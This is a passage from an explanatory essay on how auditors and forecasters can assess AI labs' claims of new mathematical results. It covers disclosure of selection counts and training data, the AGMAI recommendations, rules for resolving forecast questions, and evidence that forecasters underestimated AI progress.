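| Data cutoff date of the model behind the demo | Which controls and fresh tasks are valid | OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5, with a vague date |
| Tool and reasoning logs | Whether the model looked the answer up | Logs that First Proof published; Aletheia's logs, which DeepMind's team read itself |
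| Number of problems and attempts | How surprising one success is | Aletheia's 700 problems; Epoch AI's full count of attempts |
| Prompts and human edits | Whether a person supplied the idea | Ten of OpenAI's October 2026 results |

No lab seems to have published a search of its training data for a headline proof or film clip, and no outside evaluator seems to have run such a search on a closed lab's data. First Proof and Epoch AI avoid the question by controlling the task and the tools.

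The fullest disclosure by a lab so far concerns selection. Feng and colleagues published the counts for every stage of their selection, including the 137 answers that were fundamentally flawed, and say that they emphasised these numbers on Tao's advice. OpenAI disclosed some of this information in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The release covers 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so by its count the model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000. They contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The 4,000 figure counts problems, not attempts, and the model may have tried some problems many times.

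OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of three hours of computing per result, but this average can mislead an auditor about the most important result. That result is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues call it unprecedented if true. OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than three hours.

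Outside pressure has had some effect. In September OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they set up an independent, unpaid group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). More than 600 people answered its call for views. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks labs to improve disclosure and to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI says it drew on the group's recommendations for the October release, but it still produced those results with an internal model.

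If a lab refuses every request, that is only weak evidence that it copied, because labs have legal and commercial reasons to keep their data private. If 95% of labs with a copied demo would refuse, and 90% of labs with an original one would, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is 1.06.

### When a forecaster should count a claim

Forecasters face the same uncertainty, but their questions have to resolve on a set date. A question such as "Will an AI solve a well-known open problem by the end of 2027?" may resolve a week before someone finds a 40-year-old paper that already contains the solution.

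Waiting for the evidence usually has little downside. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, without publishing the proofs. The papers came out 15 days later. Leech and colleagues found that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, together under 5% of the 372 problems. A forecaster who waited two weeks for the papers no longer had to rely on the company's word.

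Official recognition can take much longer. OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but formal validation for the Millennium Prize may take several years, so a forecasting question tied to the prize could stay open long after mathematicians consider the problem settled.

The wording of the problem needs as much care as the date. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a run by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which an agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Problem 741 is about the "density" of a set, and the agent disproved the statement under one reading of that word, proved it under a second and left it open under a third. The answer to a forecast question about how many problems the agent solved could have been nine, seven or four.

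A few rules prevent most of these disputes.

1. Name the exact statement, ideally a formal one that someone fixed before the attempt. Epoch AI did this for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours the plane needs, by splitting it into separate conjectures for five, six and seven.
2. Say who decides that the problem was open, and on what date. A lab's press release is a poor judge, since OpenAI described its August problems as having seen "no progress on the main result" for a decade.
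3. Set a waiting period after publication, such as 90 days, and make the answer final when it ends.
4. Ask about correctness and novelty in two separate questions, so that an old paper can overturn one answer without touching the other.

The waiting period catches only some rediscoveries. If 26% of claims have a hidden source, as estimated for the proof demo, and half of those sources surface within 90 days, then 13% of claims fail during the wait, and about 15% of those that pass still have an undiscovered source. A forecaster who can't accept that error should ask whether the problem was on a named list of open problems on a given day, instead of whether the result is new. That question has a clear answer, but the answer depends on whether anyone had noticed a solution, not on whether one existed.

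### The cost of too much doubt

All these reasons for suspicion can make a forecaster too skeptical. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Suppose 85 of 100 announced results hold up as new. A forecaster who gives each one 85% averages 0.13. One who believes nearly everything, at 99%, averages 0.15, while one who distrusts everything, at 30%, averages 0.43, almost three times as high.

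Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who had taken the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

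Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. He estimated that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthroughs, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

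Todd's explanation is directly relevant to novelty claims. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He had also expected the faster pace of progress since 2024 to slow down again, and had underestimated how quickly scores climb once a model gets off the bottom of a benchmark.

His tally is less damning than it looks because the misses share a cause. A forecaster who underestimates the overall pace of AI will be too low on mathematics, coding and revenue, which is closer to one mistake than to three. Forecasts over a single year have also done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and models scored 82%. The large errors came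 in longer-range forecasts and on questions about new mathematics, where people had no recent trend to extend.

Tao observes that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would like it to be. Sceptics can do this as easily as company leaders. A forecaster was right to discount OpenAI's October 2025 claim about ten Erdős problems, but the episode was little evidence of what models would soon be able to do. Seven months later, another OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. A rediscovery can even be a reason to raise a forecast, because a model that finds a forgotten proof without having seen it has shown that it can find proofs of that difficulty.
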